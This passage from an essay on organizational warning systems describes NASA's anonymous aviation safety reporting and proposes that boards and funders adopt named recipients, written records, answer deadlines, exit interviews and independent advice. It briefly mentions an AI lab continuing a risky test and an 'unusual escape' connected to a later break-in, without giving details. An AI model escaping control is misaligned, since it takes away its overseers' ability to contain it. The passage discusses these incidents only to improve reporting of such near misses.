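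At a small company, an anonymous form gives limited protection because the details of a report may identify its writer. An outside operator can help by asking follow-up questions through an anonymous inbox and agreeing with the writer on which details to pass on. It can also ask for evidence before forwarding an accusation, which makes frivolous complaints easier to spot.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

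In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the program to NASA, which cannot punish them. The FAA still funds it.

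Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA, whose analysts read them and may phone the sender with questions. The analysts then remove names and other identifying details and return the part of the form that identifies the sender, who keeps it as proof of filing. After that, NASA has no name that anyone could demand. Analysts alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publish edited reports in a database. NASA has received roughly two million reports and says it has never revealed a sender's identity.

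The FAA also offers limited immunity, which gives pilots a selfish reason to report their own mistakes. It will not fine someone or suspend their license for a violation if they sent NASA a report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime or an accident. The FAA may still record the violation, but it cannot use the report as evidence.

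Under these rules, fewer warnings are lost at the second step, deciding to speak, and more reach other companies with the same problem. False reports are also less dangerous, because the FAA does not punish anyone based on a report. For the same reason, the system would be of little use for a warning about a dishonest chief executive. NASA does not verify most reports, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so the database cannot show how often a hazard occurs.

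AI companies could report near misses to a similar body. An employee who had let a risky test continue, as on-call staff at OpenAI did in June 2026, could explain what they saw and why continuing seemed safe. Other companies could then look for the same warning signs in their own tests. Most AI workers have no license that a regulator could suspend, so the immunity would have to come mainly from their employers, who would need to promise not to punish anyone for sending a report or for an honest mistake described in it.

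Removing names would protect people less than it does in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual escape could identify the team. The body could publish the general lesson without the story, perhaps after a delay of several months, and still warn the other companies' security teams privately within days. Attackers might exploit a published flaw, so some details would have to stay private anyway.

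### Simpler rules for boards and funders

A board or funder can adopt some useful rules without new technology or a change in the law.

| Rule | Loss it reduces | In a small field | Protection against false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named recipient outside management | Warnings that never reach anyone with power | Name two people, so that staff can avoid a friend of the accused | The recipient hears the accused before recommending a penalty |
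| A written record | Warnings that people forget, soften or disbelieve | Keep the source's name in a separate file | The record separates what the source saw from what others told them |
| A deadline to answer | Warnings that people believe but do not act on | Send the answer through the recipient, so managers need not know who asked | The answer can be that the concern is unfounded, with reasons |
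| Exit interviews with directors | Problems that staff notice but do not report | Interview everyone who leaves, and raise findings in batches | Directors compare accounts from people who left at different times |
| Independent advice before reporting | Silence due to fear or doubt | Choose an adviser with no ties to the field, and leave out names | The adviser can talk someone out of a weak accusation |

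The person who receives warnings should have direct access to the board and no reason to fear the chief executive. An outside lawyer appointed by the independent directors would be better than a director who is an old friend of the chief executive. Funders need a named recipient too, since nobody in effective altruism was responsible for collecting concerns about Sam Bankman-Fried. They can also make these rules a condition of their grants.

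A record of a warning is most useful if the recipient writes it the same day and the source checks it for errors. A half-page note from 2018 could have settled much of the dispute over what people told Will MacAskill about Bankman-Fried. But notes can leak or come out in a lawsuit, and an old accusation could harm an innocent person for years. The recipient should therefore keep the accused's answer in the same file, and delete unsupported accusations after a fixed period unless the law requires keeping them.

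Deadlines for answering a warning should depend on the danger. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days after OpenAI resumed its tests, so an answer that took a month would have come too late. A warning about a running test needs an answer within a day, and the company should pause the test if none arrives. An accusation of dishonesty can wait a few weeks while the accused looks for documents. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives did get an answer, so a deadline alone is not enough. The rule should also let an employee appeal to an independent director if executives reject a warning of severe harm.

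Exit interviews bring directors information that would otherwise leave with the employee. Suppose ten people leave a company in a year, each has a 30% chance of knowing about a serious problem, and half of those who know would mention it if a director asked. The chance that the board hears about it is then

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

If only two people leave, the chance is 28%, so directors of small organizations should also talk regularly to current staff. Departing staff may still hold equity or need a reference. The company should confirm in writing that nothing they tell a director can breach a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement. Some of them will be bitter, but a director can ask what they saw, who else was there and whether any document shows it.

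Independent advice helps people before they have told anyone at the company. The British charity Protect, founded in 1993 as Public Concern at Work, runs a free and confidential legal advice line for people thinking of reporting wrongdoing. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask, for example, whether a certain kind of monitoring is normal for a certain kind of test, without naming the company or model.

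Good advice can make the warnings that employees go on to report more credible. Suppose 100 employees have sound concerns and 100 have mistaken ones. If advisers persuade 10 of the first group and 60 of the second to drop the matter, 90 of the remaining 130 warnings are sound, or 69% instead of 50%. But ten sound warnings also go unheard, so an adviser should explain the evidence and the risks and leave the decision to the employee.

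The best time to ask a lawyer is before copying a document or messaging an outsider, because either act may breach a contract even if the concern is justified. The company's own lawyers are the wrong people to ask because they represent the company. An independent lawyer must normally keep the conversation confidential and can suggest a safer way to give the same warning, such as describing the danger to the board without attaching the document.
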